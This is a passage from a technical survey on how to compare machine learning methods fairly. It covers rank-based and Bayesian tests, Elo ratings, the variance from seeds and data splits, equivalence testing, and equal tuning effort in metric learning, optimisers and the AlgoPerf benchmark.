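Their alternative, the Multiple Comparison Matrix, is a grid with a row and a column for each method. Each cell compares two methods and contains the average difference in score, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Adding or removing other methods cannot change a cell. For the classifiers MultiROCKET and ROCKET, the average difference is 0.0119, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and p = 0.0023.

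This stability has two drawbacks. The matrix orders the methods by average accuracy, which brings back the assumption that a point is worth the same on every dataset. And without a correction, a large matrix will contain some false alarms. In the five-method example, one of the ten pairs tested, InceptionTime and its hybrid version, is marked significant with p = 0.0489 and an average difference of 0.0033. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues answer that a proper correction would also have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which is not feasible, and that the risk of a false alarm for each pair matters more than the risk for the whole study. They advise treating the p-value as a description of the difference on the benchmark, not as a forecast for new datasets.

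Demšar has moved further from the original procedure than this. In *Time for a Change* (2016), Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues urge the field to give up significance tests altogether. A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the methods were equal, but researchers want the probability that one method is better. No two methods are exactly equal, so with enough datasets any difference becomes significant, however trivial. Benavoli and colleagues propose Bayesian tests, which estimate the wanted probability directly and can also conclude that two methods are practically equivalent. Seven years later, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues observed that Bayesian tests had not become widespread and that the use of the diagram had hardly changed.

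### In defence of mean ranks

Mean ranks are still used despite these criticisms, partly because they are convenient. They work with any score, including errors in dollars and errors in wine quality, which can't be averaged together. *Robust Weight Imprinting* uses them because the accuracy that any method can reach varies widely across its tasks. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025), a thesis that repeats the case against the diagram, still credits it with a significant benefit, which is that it condenses a large amount of information into an easily understood form.

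There is also a theoretical defence, which comes from the study of voting. If each dataset is a voter that ranks the methods, ordering the methods by mean rank is the same as using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place. *ArrowFlow* (2026) summarises the relevant result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, in its discussion of ways to combine rankings. With three or more candidates, no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions:

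- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, not on where they place C.
- No single voter decides the outcome alone.

The mean rank breaks the condition about C, but every other rule that always turns rankings into an overall ranking must also break one of the three conditions. According to the same survey of earlier work, the Borda count gives the most likely true ranking under a particular model of how voters make errors, so it is not an arbitrary choice.

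Comparing methods only in pairs avoids the influence of a third method, C, but the pairwise results may not form a ranking. Suppose three datasets rank three methods A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A then beats B on two datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. All three methods have a mean rank of 2, which is a reasonable summary, but no ordering agrees with all three pairwise results. Average scores always give an ordering, and the order of any two methods doesn't depend on the others. But averages use the sizes of the scores, which brings back the problem of comparing unlike datasets.

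The theorem supports using the mean rank to order a set of methods. It does not justify the Nemenyi test, which uses mean ranks to decide whether A differs from B even when their own scores are available. Nor does it solve the problem of a badly chosen set. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) recalculated the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, using several voting rules, and found that adding new systems changed the Borda ranking of the existing ones. Under some rules, the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places on GLUE. A mean rank is therefore easiest to interpret when researchers choose the competitors in advance, state the reason for their choice, and report the pairwise results alongside it.

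### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

A different way to summarise wins and losses is to give each method a strength and estimate the strengths from the results. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, treats a dataset as a match between each pair of methods. If method i has strength w_i and method j has strength w_j, then

probability that i beats j = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

A method with twice the strength of another should beat it on two datasets out of three. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same idea on another scale:

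probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, ranks methods by Elo rating, as Chatbot Arena does for language models. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

On a complete table, these ratings give the same order as mean ranks, so they don't avoid the problem with mean ranks. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that Bradley–Terry is the only model of paired comparisons in which a competitor's number of wins contains all the information about its strength. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the familiar result that, when everyone plays everyone else equally often, the model ranks competitors by their win–loss records. In a complete table, every method meets every other once on every dataset. Counting ties as half a win, C4.5+m+cf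 has 28.5 wins out of 42, C4.5+m has 28, C4.5+cf has 15.5 and plain C4.5 has 12. The mean ranks give the same order because they are calculated from the same defeats. If adding another method to the table reverses the order of two methods' mean ranks, it also reverses the order of their fitted ratings.

Wainer applied a Bayesian version of the model to 16 classifiers on 132 datasets and tested how much the estimates for some classifiers depend on which others are included. In 40 trials, he estimated the win probabilities for three classifiers on 20 datasets, once from their own results and once with the other 13 classifiers included. The estimates differed by 0.006 on average, and the middle half of the differences lay between −0.020 and 0.030, so the change was small and had no consistent direction. However, the model's certainty about which method was better was higher with 16 classifiers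 than with three, probably because the model treats every match as separate evidence. A classifier has only one score on each dataset, but that score decides two matches when three classifiers are compared and 15 when 16 are compared.

The model seems to be overconfident. Wainer tested its predictions on new datasets, and the ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of the observed win rates contained between 32 and 44 per cent. The average predictions were mostly close to the truth, with errors of 0.07 or less. In ten experiments with ten classifiers on 50 datasets, the model found differences in 187 of 450 pairs where the Nemenyi procedure had found none, and it missed none of the differences that the Nemenyi procedure had found. Some of the extra differences may come from the model's overconfidence.

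Copies of a method are a particular problem for Elo ratings, which *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as vulnerable to redundancy. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), a simulation added eight near-copies to a field of eight agents, and the ranking algorithms generally made larger errors about the original eight, which is the same problem that weak variants cause. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that a single number for each competitor also cannot express a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

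These ratings work better than mean ranks when a table has missing results. A method may run out of memory or time on some datasets, and there is no agreed way to rank a method that has no score. In the Bradley–Terry model, a missing result is a match that was not played, and the remaining matches still determine the strengths. When Wainer deleted one classifier's results on two of 20 datasets, the other pairwise probabilities hardly changed. The classifier had ranked first, with a 0.51 probability of beating the runner-up. After the deletion the two swapped places, again with a probability of 0.51.

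## Deep-learning comparisons rerun with every source of chance varied

Demšar's tests take each score in the table as given. In deep learning, each score depends on the data split, the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples and the search, often partly random, that picks the settings. Researchers usually allow for chance by training a few times from different starting weights and averaging the scores. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) checked whether this is enough.

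The experiments used five tasks. Two were image tasks, sorting small photographs into ten classes and labelling every pixel of a photograph with the object it belongs to. In two others, the language model BERT judged whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether one text follows from another (RTE). In the fifth, a small network predicted how strongly protein fragments bind to a molecule that helps immune cells recognise infected cells.

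For each source of chance, they trained the network 200 times, changing only that source's seed. They varied the data with the bootstrap, which draws a training set at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others are left out. The test set comes from the examples left out. To vary the tuning, they ran each of three search procedures 20 times, trying up to 200 settings per search and keeping everything else fixed.

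They also did 200 runs with every seed fixed. They could not make the program perfectly repeatable, so scores on the pixel-labelling task still varied. Changing the graphics processor or the PyTorch version also changed the results.

### The largest source of variation

The choice of data caused the most variance, so the usual practice of changing only the starting weights misses the largest source. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data. The order of the training examples caused about as much as starting weights, and so did repeating the tuning search, on average. The sources interact, so their variances do not add up to the total.

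Much of the variance from the data comes from the limited size of the test sets. If a classifier errs with probability p on each of n independent test cases, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). At 90 per cent accuracy, this is 0.3 points on 10,000 test cases and 1.8 points on 277. On the three classification tasks, the measured standard deviation was close to the value from this formula.

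Bouthillier and colleagues then compared the total variation with the improvements that successive papers had reported on Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores. The two were similar in size, and the average published improvement was about two standard deviations of a single run. If two equally good methods each ran once, independently, their scores would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

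### Why more randomness gives a better estimate

The ideal way to estimate a method's average score is to repeat everything for each measurement, including the tuning search. With 200 settings per search, a hundred measurements take 20,000 training runs. Searching once and reusing the chosen settings takes about 300.

The trouble with the cheap way is that all the runs share whatever stays fixed. If the one search happened to pick settings that suit one particular split, every later run uses them. The scores are then correlated. If each run has variance V and the average correlation between runs is ρ, the average of k runs has

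variance = V/k + ρV(k−1)/k

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of a hundred runs has a variance of 0.505V, about the same as the mean of two independent runs.

Adding a source of randomness, such as changing the data split between runs, can make the average score more accurate even if single scores vary more. Scores from a fixed split vary less, but they all share an effect specific to that split, which averaging cannot remove. Changing the split from run to run lets this effect start to average out.

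The experiments confirmed this. When only the starting weights varied, a hundred runs that shared one tuning search were equivalent to at most about two ideal measurements. When only the data varied, they were equivalent to between two and ten, depending on the task. When everything except the tuning varied, they were equivalent to between two and a hundred, and on the least favourable task the single tuning search still limited them to about two. The hundred runs took 21 hours, while a hundred ideal measurements took 1,070, about 51 times as long.

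### The probability that A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues also proposed a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. The researcher runs A and B in pairs, using the same split and seeds for both runs in a pair, so that each pair forms a block within the dataset. Networks with different designs cannot usefully share starting weights, but giving them the same seed does no harm.

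The share of pairs that A wins estimates the probability that A beats B, and resampling the pairs many times gives a confidence interval for it. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. If A wins 21 of 29 pairs, the interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.86, so A counts as better. The second condition is lenient, because A fails it only when the whole interval is at or below 0.75.

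The figure of 29 pairs comes from a formula that keeps both false alarms and missed improvements at 5 per cent when A truly wins 75 per cent of the time. If A truly wins 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives 181. But the formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, whereas the proposed rule compares each run only with its partner. The corresponding formula for counting wins in pairs gives 44 at the 75 per cent rate, so 29 is probably too few.

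In simulations based on the five tasks, the rules had these error rates:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average 50 runs and require a gap as large as a typical published improvement | under 5% | about 90% |
| Require A to win often enough in 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

The averaging rule does badly because its threshold is a gap of two standard deviations. At that gap, A wins about 92 per cent of independent runs, so the rule rejects most improvements that the 75 per cent standard would accept. The table's results therefore don't count against t-tests, which also compare averages but take the measured variance into account.

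Like the sign test, the rule ignores the size of each win. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, trained BERT and a related model, XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa usually did a little better but occasionally failed badly, so it won roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the single-split comparisons even though BERT had a slightly higher average score. A rule with a 75 per cent threshold could favour the method with the lower average. That method may suit someone who can spot a failed run and train again, but not someone whose software trains a new model automatically for every customer.

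BERT, the method with the higher average, came first in 56 per cent of the repeated experiments when results were averaged over 20 splits, only slightly better than a coin toss. With a single split it came first in 24 per cent, and adding test data to that split did not help.

### Repeated splits are not independent

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and each random split sets aside 200 for testing. On average, two such splits share 640 of their 800 training examples and 40 of their 200 test examples, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the 1,000 examples are unusually easy, all the splits will be easy, and making more of them will not reveal the problem.

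Let σ² be the variance of the score from one split, and τ the covariance between the scores from two splits, which measures how much they vary together. The average over K splits has

Var = σ²/K + τ(K−1)/K

This is the formula for correlated runs again, with τ in place of ρV. As K grows, the variance falls towards τ but not below it.

Estimating τ is difficult. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proved that no formula of the usual kind, built from the test errors and their squares and products, gives an unbiased estimate of this variance in general. They suggested an approximation instead:

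τ ≈ σ² × n_test / (n_test + n_train)

This would be exact if a model's errors on the test examples did not depend on its training data, so that the scores were correlated only because the test sets overlap. With a fifth of the data in the test set, τ is 0.2σ², and the mean score over ten splits has a variance of 0.28σ², nearly three times the 0.1σ² for the mean of ten independent scores.

A naive t-test on the K paired differences makes two mistakes. It leaves out τ, and it estimates σ² from the spread between splits, which is too small because the splits resemble each other. If S² is the variance of the K differences, the naive test uses S²/K as the squared standard error. Under the approximation it should use

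S² × (1/K + n_test/n_train)

For 80/20 splits, the correct figure is 1 + K/4 times the naive one. If two methods are equally good and their differences are normally distributed, a naive test at the 5 per cent level gives the following results.

| Splits | Naive t is too large by a factor of | Actual rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 70% |

Adding splits makes the naive test worse, and with enough of them almost any two methods will test as significantly different. Ordinary cross-validation does not avoid the problem. With ten folds, no test example appears twice, but any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio found that most significance tests in use ignored the variability from the choice of training set. In their simulations, tests that used their new variance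 estimates did not give too many false alarms and had good power.

### What twenty splits are worth

Eve and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated splitting by the sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of K splits. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, with a fifth of the data used for testing, 20 splits give a gain of 4.2, and more splits can never raise it above 5.

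On simulated data, ridge regression, a stable linear method, came close to this limit, with a gain of 4.8 after 200 splits. A small neural network reached 10, and a method that draws new random features at every run reached 15. On real data (tissue images with and without tumours, and the Yelp reviews), 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11.

The approximation underestimates the gain from repeated splits here because it assumes the model's errors don't depend on its training data. Two networks trained on different splits often make different mistakes on the same test example, so testing on that example again gives new information. Eve and colleagues therefore multiply the test fraction by the correlation between the two models' errors. A gain of 11 after 20 splits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Ridge regression produces nearly the same model each time, so its errors repeat and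 the older approximation works well.

However, the sample gain covers only the noise from a limited test set. Eve and colleagues isolated that noise by subtracting each model's score on a very large separate set, which also removed the differences in quality between models trained on different data. Twenty splits can therefore reduce test-set noise as much as 11 times the test data would, but they don't replace a dataset 11 times as large. Twenty splits also ranked two methods correctly more often than one split did, but a significance test within a single cross-validation run detected the difference far less often, and adding splits did not change that.

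Retraining on one fixed split, as deep-learning researchers often do, helps less because it averages out errors that change with the seed but not errors that depend on which examples are in the test set. It doesn't help if the algorithm has no random elements.

Splitting takes computing time, so it helps to know when to stop. Eve and colleagues calculate how similar the errors from the first few splits are. In 663 simulated set-ups, the similarity after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the eventual gain. If the early errors are very similar, further splits will probably add little.

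### Unstable training sizes and training logs

The risk of relying on a single run also depends on the amount of training data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained networks that predict a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. They used six regression datasets and nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, with 50 repetitions at each size. For some methods, the variance of the scores rose to a peak at intermediate sizes instead of falling steadily with more data, as one would expect.

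Scores varied most for a single network that learns its own level of uncertainty, on data about bicycle rentals in Seoul. At the dataset size where the variance peaked, the typical error of a single run's score was 93.6 per cent of the average score, and only 5.9 per cent of runs came within a tenth of the average. On a dataset about robot arms, the figures were 40.4 and 14.0 per cent. The robot-arm peak stayed at 500 examples whether Zhan and colleagues used 20, 30 or 50 repetitions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. Methods without a learned uncertainty output usually had no such peaks, and a different training objective greatly reduced them. Researchers can therefore save computing by doing a few runs at every dataset size and adding more where the variance is high.

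Another way to save computing is to use information that the runs already produce. A run that is ahead early in training often finishes ahead. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, used the loss on validation data (examples set aside for monitoring) a third of the way through training. The method fits the relationship between this loss and final accuracy across runs, then subtracts the part of each run's accuracy that the early loss predicts. If the correlation is 0.4, the variance falls by 0.4², or 16 per cent. The adjustment is separate for each network, because a shared one could remove a real difference between them. It changes the confidence interval but not the reported gap.

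Huang tested this on three networks and three image datasets, with 50 runs for each combination. At best, the interval became 8.8 per cent narrower, equivalent to adding about ten runs. In one of the nine comparisons it became slightly wider, and with only ten runs per network it was wider in all nine. Searching hundreds of log statistics for the one that best predicted accuracy often gave worse results, because the chosen statistic's apparent correlation was partly luck. The networks differed by at least one percentage point, while all the intervals were within a quarter of a point on either side, so the adjustment did not affect any conclusion. It would matter only in much closer comparisons.

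### Showing that two methods are equally good

Sometimes researchers want to show that a method that is simpler or needs less computation is as good as an established one. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a test with two or three runs per method will miss most real differences. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend first choosing a margin, a difference too small to matter, and then taking as the null hypothesis that the methods differ by at least that much. The researcher tries to reject this hypothesis with two one-sided tests, one in each direction. At the 5 per cent level, this means the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

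Their example compares training an image model with a standard sampler and with a modified one. The score is the AUC for telling familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones, and the margin is 0.01.

| | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified sampler | 0.7003 | 0.7155 | 0.7079 |
| Standard sampler | 0.6998 | 0.7047 | 0.7022 |
| Difference | 0.0005 | 0.0108 | 0.0056 |

The average difference of 0.0056 is well inside the margin, but the equivalence test does not show that the methods are equivalent (p = 0.33). The standard deviations of the two methods' scores are 0.0107 and 0.0035, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.0080. With so few runs, the 90 per cent interval goes from −0.032 to 0.043, so the scores are also compatible with a difference several times the margin.

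Knopov and Shvai calculate how many runs per method would be enough. If the methods are truly identical and s is the standard deviation between runs, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about

n = 2s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

Here s is 0.0080, so n is 10.9 runs per method, or 12 after allowing for the uncertainty in s. With two runs per method, the experiment had about a 3 per cent chance of success and was almost bound to be inconclusive. Halving the margin from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the required number of runs per method to 45. If the true difference is 0.0056 instead of zero, each method needs about 42 runs even with the 0.01 margin.

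These numbers depend on a value of s from four runs, and the plausible range for n extends from 4 into the thousands. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tried this on 1,000 small networks that differed only in their seeds. When they used a five-run pilot and then the formula, the equivalence test succeeded in 60 to 66 per cent of attempts instead of 80, because most pilots underestimated the variance and many missed the rare bad seeds. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the rate to between 78 and 80 per cent but required more runs.

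On some tasks, showing that two methods are equivalent takes an impractical number of runs. When BERT models from different pretraining runs were trained on RTE, the standard deviation between runs was 6 percentage points. Showing equivalence within one point would take 636 runs per method, and even a margin of five points would take 27.

The Bayesian version of this idea is the region of practical equivalence, the range of differences that the analyst treats as zero. Benavoli and colleagues set it at one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. Their analysis gives a probability distribution for the true difference, and so the probabilities that A is better by more than the margin, that B is, and that the two are practically equal. Williams suggests drawing a conclusion only if one of these probabilities reaches a threshold such as 0.95.

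The same scores can illustrate the calculation if runs with the same seed are treated as pairs, although the original experiment was not planned that way. In Williams's version, the true difference follows a t distribution with one degree of freedom, centred on the average difference, 0.0056, and scaled by the standard error of the paired differences, 0.005. The probability is then 0.62 that the two samplers are practically equal (within 0.01), 0.28 that the modified sampler is better by more than 0.01, and 0.10 that the standard one is. None of these is near 0.95, so the result is inconclusive. The paired equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.28, the larger of the two outer probabilities. It requires each of them to be below 0.05, while Williams's rule requires their sum to be below 0.05 and is therefore slightly stricter.

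More data do not always settle a comparison. In Williams's mouse-video comparison, with a sample size of 176, logistic regression and a small neural network had an ordinary p-value of 0.38. The probability that they were practically equal was 0.660, and the probability that logistic regression was better by more than the margin was 0.326, so the p-value does not show that the two were equally good.

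Both approaches depend on the margin. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) says that analysts set its limits from experience and that no limits are uniquely correct. Williams adds that the margin may depend on how accurate the classifiers are, since one percentage point matters more when errors are few. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any two methods count as equivalent, so the margin has to be chosen first. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that they chose the margin in their example during the analysis, and they treat the example only as an illustration.

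### This test set or new test data

In the sampler example, as in most benchmark comparisons, every run used the same test images. Extra runs make the result for those images more certain, but they do not show whether it would hold for new ones. A test set may happen to suit one method, and more runs do not average out this interaction, just as they do not average out one between method and dataset.

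The number of runs needed to show that two methods are equivalent depends on whether the test sentences are fixed or drawn afresh for each run. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 BERT models that averaged 92 per cent accuracy on the 872 test sentences of the SST-2 task, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between models. Drawing a new set of 872 sentences would by itself cause a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The models vary less because they mostly agree on the fixed sentences, and all 25 classified the same 82 per cent correctly. Five runs per method are enough to show equivalence within one point on these sentences, but 20 would be needed if each run had new ones.

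Pairing cancels the part of the test-set noise that both methods share. Researchers can estimate the rest by resampling the test examples along with the runs, or by collecting new test examples. Redrawing the split for every run, as Bouthillier and colleagues did, also varies the test examples. These measures support claims about more data from the same source, such as further film reviews, but claims about other kinds of text require other datasets.

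## Equal tuning effort: metric learning and training algorithms

Even with shared datasets and repeated runs, researchers may tune some methods harder than others. Tuning effort depends on the tuning budget and on the search space, which is the range of settings that may be tried. Researchers usually tune their own new method with care but often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers, so part of the new method's lead may come from extra tuning.

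### Metric learning, 2006 to 2019

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same class get similar embeddings. It is mainly used for search. Given a photograph of a bird, the system returns the stored photographs with the nearest embeddings. In the standard test, the network has to group images of classes that did not appear in training. Methods differ mainly in the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls pairs of same-class images together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss, also from 2006, requires an image to be closer, by a fixed margin, to one of its own class than to one of another class.

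In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-examined metric learning after four years in which papers had often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. They found that the comparisons were unequal in several ways. For example, one widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Both networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Before any metric learning, the nearest image has the right class 48.7 per cent of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1 per cent with GoogleNet on CUB200, a set of bird photographs. On Cars196, a set of car photographs, the figures are 43.5 and 33.9 per cent. ResNet50 therefore started about 8 to 10 percentage points ahead.

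Authors also used embeddings of different lengths, and longer ones score higher. Most described the same simple way of cropping training images, but the published code for some recent papers used a more elaborate method that reduces overfitting. In the code for one 2019 paper, the authors froze part of the pretrained network and noted that this added 2 points on CUB200, but they did not mention it in the paper.

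The most serious flaw was tuning on test data. Most authors trained on half the classes, tested on the other half and kept no validation set. They checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value, and they also chose their settings by test accuracy. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings, and chance moves each test score independently with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 20 scores will overstate accuracy by about 0.9 points on average. With five settings the overstatement is about 0.6 points, and with a hundred it is about 1.25. A team that tunes more will therefore tend to report a higher score even if its method is no better.

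The old methods had the opposite problem. Some of their low published scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch of training images. In a batch of 32, its contrastive loss would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The paper also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later authors cited these scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

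Musgrave and colleagues then reran 14 methods with the same network, embedding length, cropping and batch size. They tuned each method's loss settings with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick the next setting. Each round used four-fold cross-validation within the training classes, so the test classes were not used for tuning. The final figures are averages over ten training runs with the chosen settings. The table shows the percentage of images whose nearest image had the same class. Stanford Online Products contains product photographs in about 20,000 classes.

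| | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no metric learning | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Average of the 12 newer methods | 65.9 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
| Best newer method on each dataset | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

Many authors had reported relative improvements of more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss and nearly 50 per cent over the triplet loss. In the rerun, the average newer method was 2.3 points behind the contrastive loss on CUB200 and about 1 point ahead on each of the other two datasets, so it showed no overall gain across the three. It beat the triplet loss by 2.4 points on average.

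Some progress remained. ArcFace, a loss from 2019, trailed the contrastive loss by 0.6 points on CUB200 but led it by 3.7 points on Cars196 and 3.1 on Stanford Online Products. Among the 14 methods, it ranked third, second and first on those datasets. ArcFace was designed for face verification, and metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons. On a stricter measure that takes all the correct matches into account, the best newer method beat the contrastive loss by 13 per cent on Cars196 and 7 per cent on Stanford Online Products, but by less than 1 per cent on CUB200.

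Holding everything else the same can also be unfair. Musgrave and colleagues used the same batch size for every method in their main experiment, but it suited some methods better than others. When they raised it from 32 to 256, FastAP, the weakest method on CUB200, improved significantly and caught up with the rest.

### A wider search reorders the optimisers

The same problem affects comparisons of optimisers, the rules for updating a network's weights during training. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a step downhill. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous step to each new one. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a constant, ε, originally included only to prevent division by zero.

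Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out that these rules are nested. Momentum with γ = 0 is SGD. Adam turns into momentum when ε is very large. If m is the running average of the gradients, s is their typical size and η is the learning rate for momentum, giving Adam a learning rate of εη makes its step

εη × m / (s + ε) = η × m / (s/ε + 1)

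As ε grows, s/ε shrinks to zero and the step approaches η × m, which is a momentum step up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. Adam can therefore get arbitrarily close to any result that momentum can reach. The best result in a set is at least as good as the best in any subset, so fully tuned Adam does at least as well as fully tuned momentum, which does at least as well as fully tuned SGD. If an experiment gives a different order, the search must have missed good settings for the more general method.

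The argument assumes unlimited tuning, and many researchers thought it irrelevant in practice. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried, but they tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Choi and colleagues reproduced the finding with the original code on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly identical test error. In a second set of experiments, taken from a 2019 benchmark, they first tuned only the learning rate, and Adam did worse than momentum on an image task and slightly worse than SGD on text from *War and Peace*. After full tuning, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD, as expected from the nesting.

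Choi and colleagues used between 10 and 100 trials per optimiser, and found afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. The usual default for ε is 10⁻⁸, but the best values for four workloads (each a network paired with a dataset) spanned ten orders of magnitude. On one language task, Adam needed 60 per cent as many steps as momentum to reach the target error, so the choice of optimiser can still matter after thorough tuning.

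One weakness of this evidence is that Choi and colleagues chose each final search space after preliminary runs over a wider one. The trial count does not reflect this effort, which they acknowledge is hard to quantify.

With a small tuning budget, a wider search space can also make results worse. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, in a broad search space and in a narrow one inside it. With 20 trials per workload, the narrow space gave the better median result on all eight workloads. For example, ResNet50's error rate on ImageNet was 23.3 per cent with the narrow space and 24.3 per cent with the broad one. Only about a tenth of the broad space lies within the narrow ranges for both the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), so about 2 of the 20 trials would fall there.

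The choice of search space can reverse a comparison. Dahl and colleagues scored AdamW and a close relative, NAdamW, on how quickly they trained the eight workloads, where 1 is the best possible score. They used three kinds of search space for each algorithm. The first two differ in whether the search tunes β₁, which sets how much weight earlier gradients keep.

| Search space | AdamW | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|
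| β₁ tuned | 0.600 | 0.850 |
| β₁ fixed at its default | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| List of 20 settings that had worked before | 0.725 | 0.836 |

NAdamW beats AdamW in the first and last rows and matches it in the middle one. But a researcher who gave AdamW the list and NAdamW the fixed β₁ could report a win for AdamW, 0.725 to 0.600, with 20 trials for each. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning protocol, including the search space, has to count as part of the training algorithm. Two versions of AdamW with different search spaces are then different methods.

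### How AlgoPerf equalises tuning

Dahl and colleagues built the AlgoPerf benchmark on this principle for MLCommons, an organisation that runs machine-learning benchmarks. AlgoPerf began with eight fixed workloads: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images (two workloads), recognising speech (two workloads), predicting properties of molecules, and translating text. Every submission runs on the same type of machine. The organisers supply the networks, the data processing and the timing code, and submitters control only the training algorithm, including the batch size.

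A submission's score depends on how long it takes to reach a target validation score on each workload. Dahl and colleagues set the targets from the best results of four popular optimisers after extensive tuning. A shared target avoids the common mistake of comparing a method tuned for speed with one tuned for the lowest possible error. In one test, Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW twice, with limits of 186,666 and 233,333 steps. The errors were almost the same, 22.7 and 22.6 per cent, but the run with the lower limit was much faster. A rival could have beaten the slower version only because it had not been tuned for speed.

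Submitters choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supply one search space for all the workloads, and the organisers run a fixed number of trials from it on each workload and keep the fastest. The original design had 20 trials, but the organisers cut this to five for the first competition. They ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds and took the median time. Under self-tuning, a submission gets no outside trials. It must use one setting everywhere or adjust itself during training, and any time spent adjusting counts towards its training time. To compensate, it could run for up to three times as long.

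The competition also tested whether submissions had been fitted too closely to the known workloads. The organisers prepared three variants of each workload, with changes such as a different activation function or normalisation layer. They randomly chose which variants to use only after the submissions were final. A submission that failed on a variant lost its score on the original workload too.

One remaining weakness was that the organisers dropped the original design's separate test targets to save effort, so they used the same validation data to pick the fastest trial and to judge whether it had succeeded. Musgrave and colleagues criticised much the same practice in metric learning, but the problem is smaller here because every submission had the same number of attempts.

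### Results of the first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the competition, which received 18 submissions from 10 teams. A submission scores lower on a workload the longer it takes relative to the fastest submission, and its scores are averaged over the workloads. It scores zero on a workload if it misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest. The table gives the main results under external tuning, where the baseline was NAdamW.

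| Submission | Score | Workloads that counted, of 8 | Average speed-up over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 7 | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 6 | 27% |
| Generalized Adam | 0.64 | 6 | 11% |
| NAdamW baseline | 0.57 | 6 | 0% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.47 | 4 | 24% |

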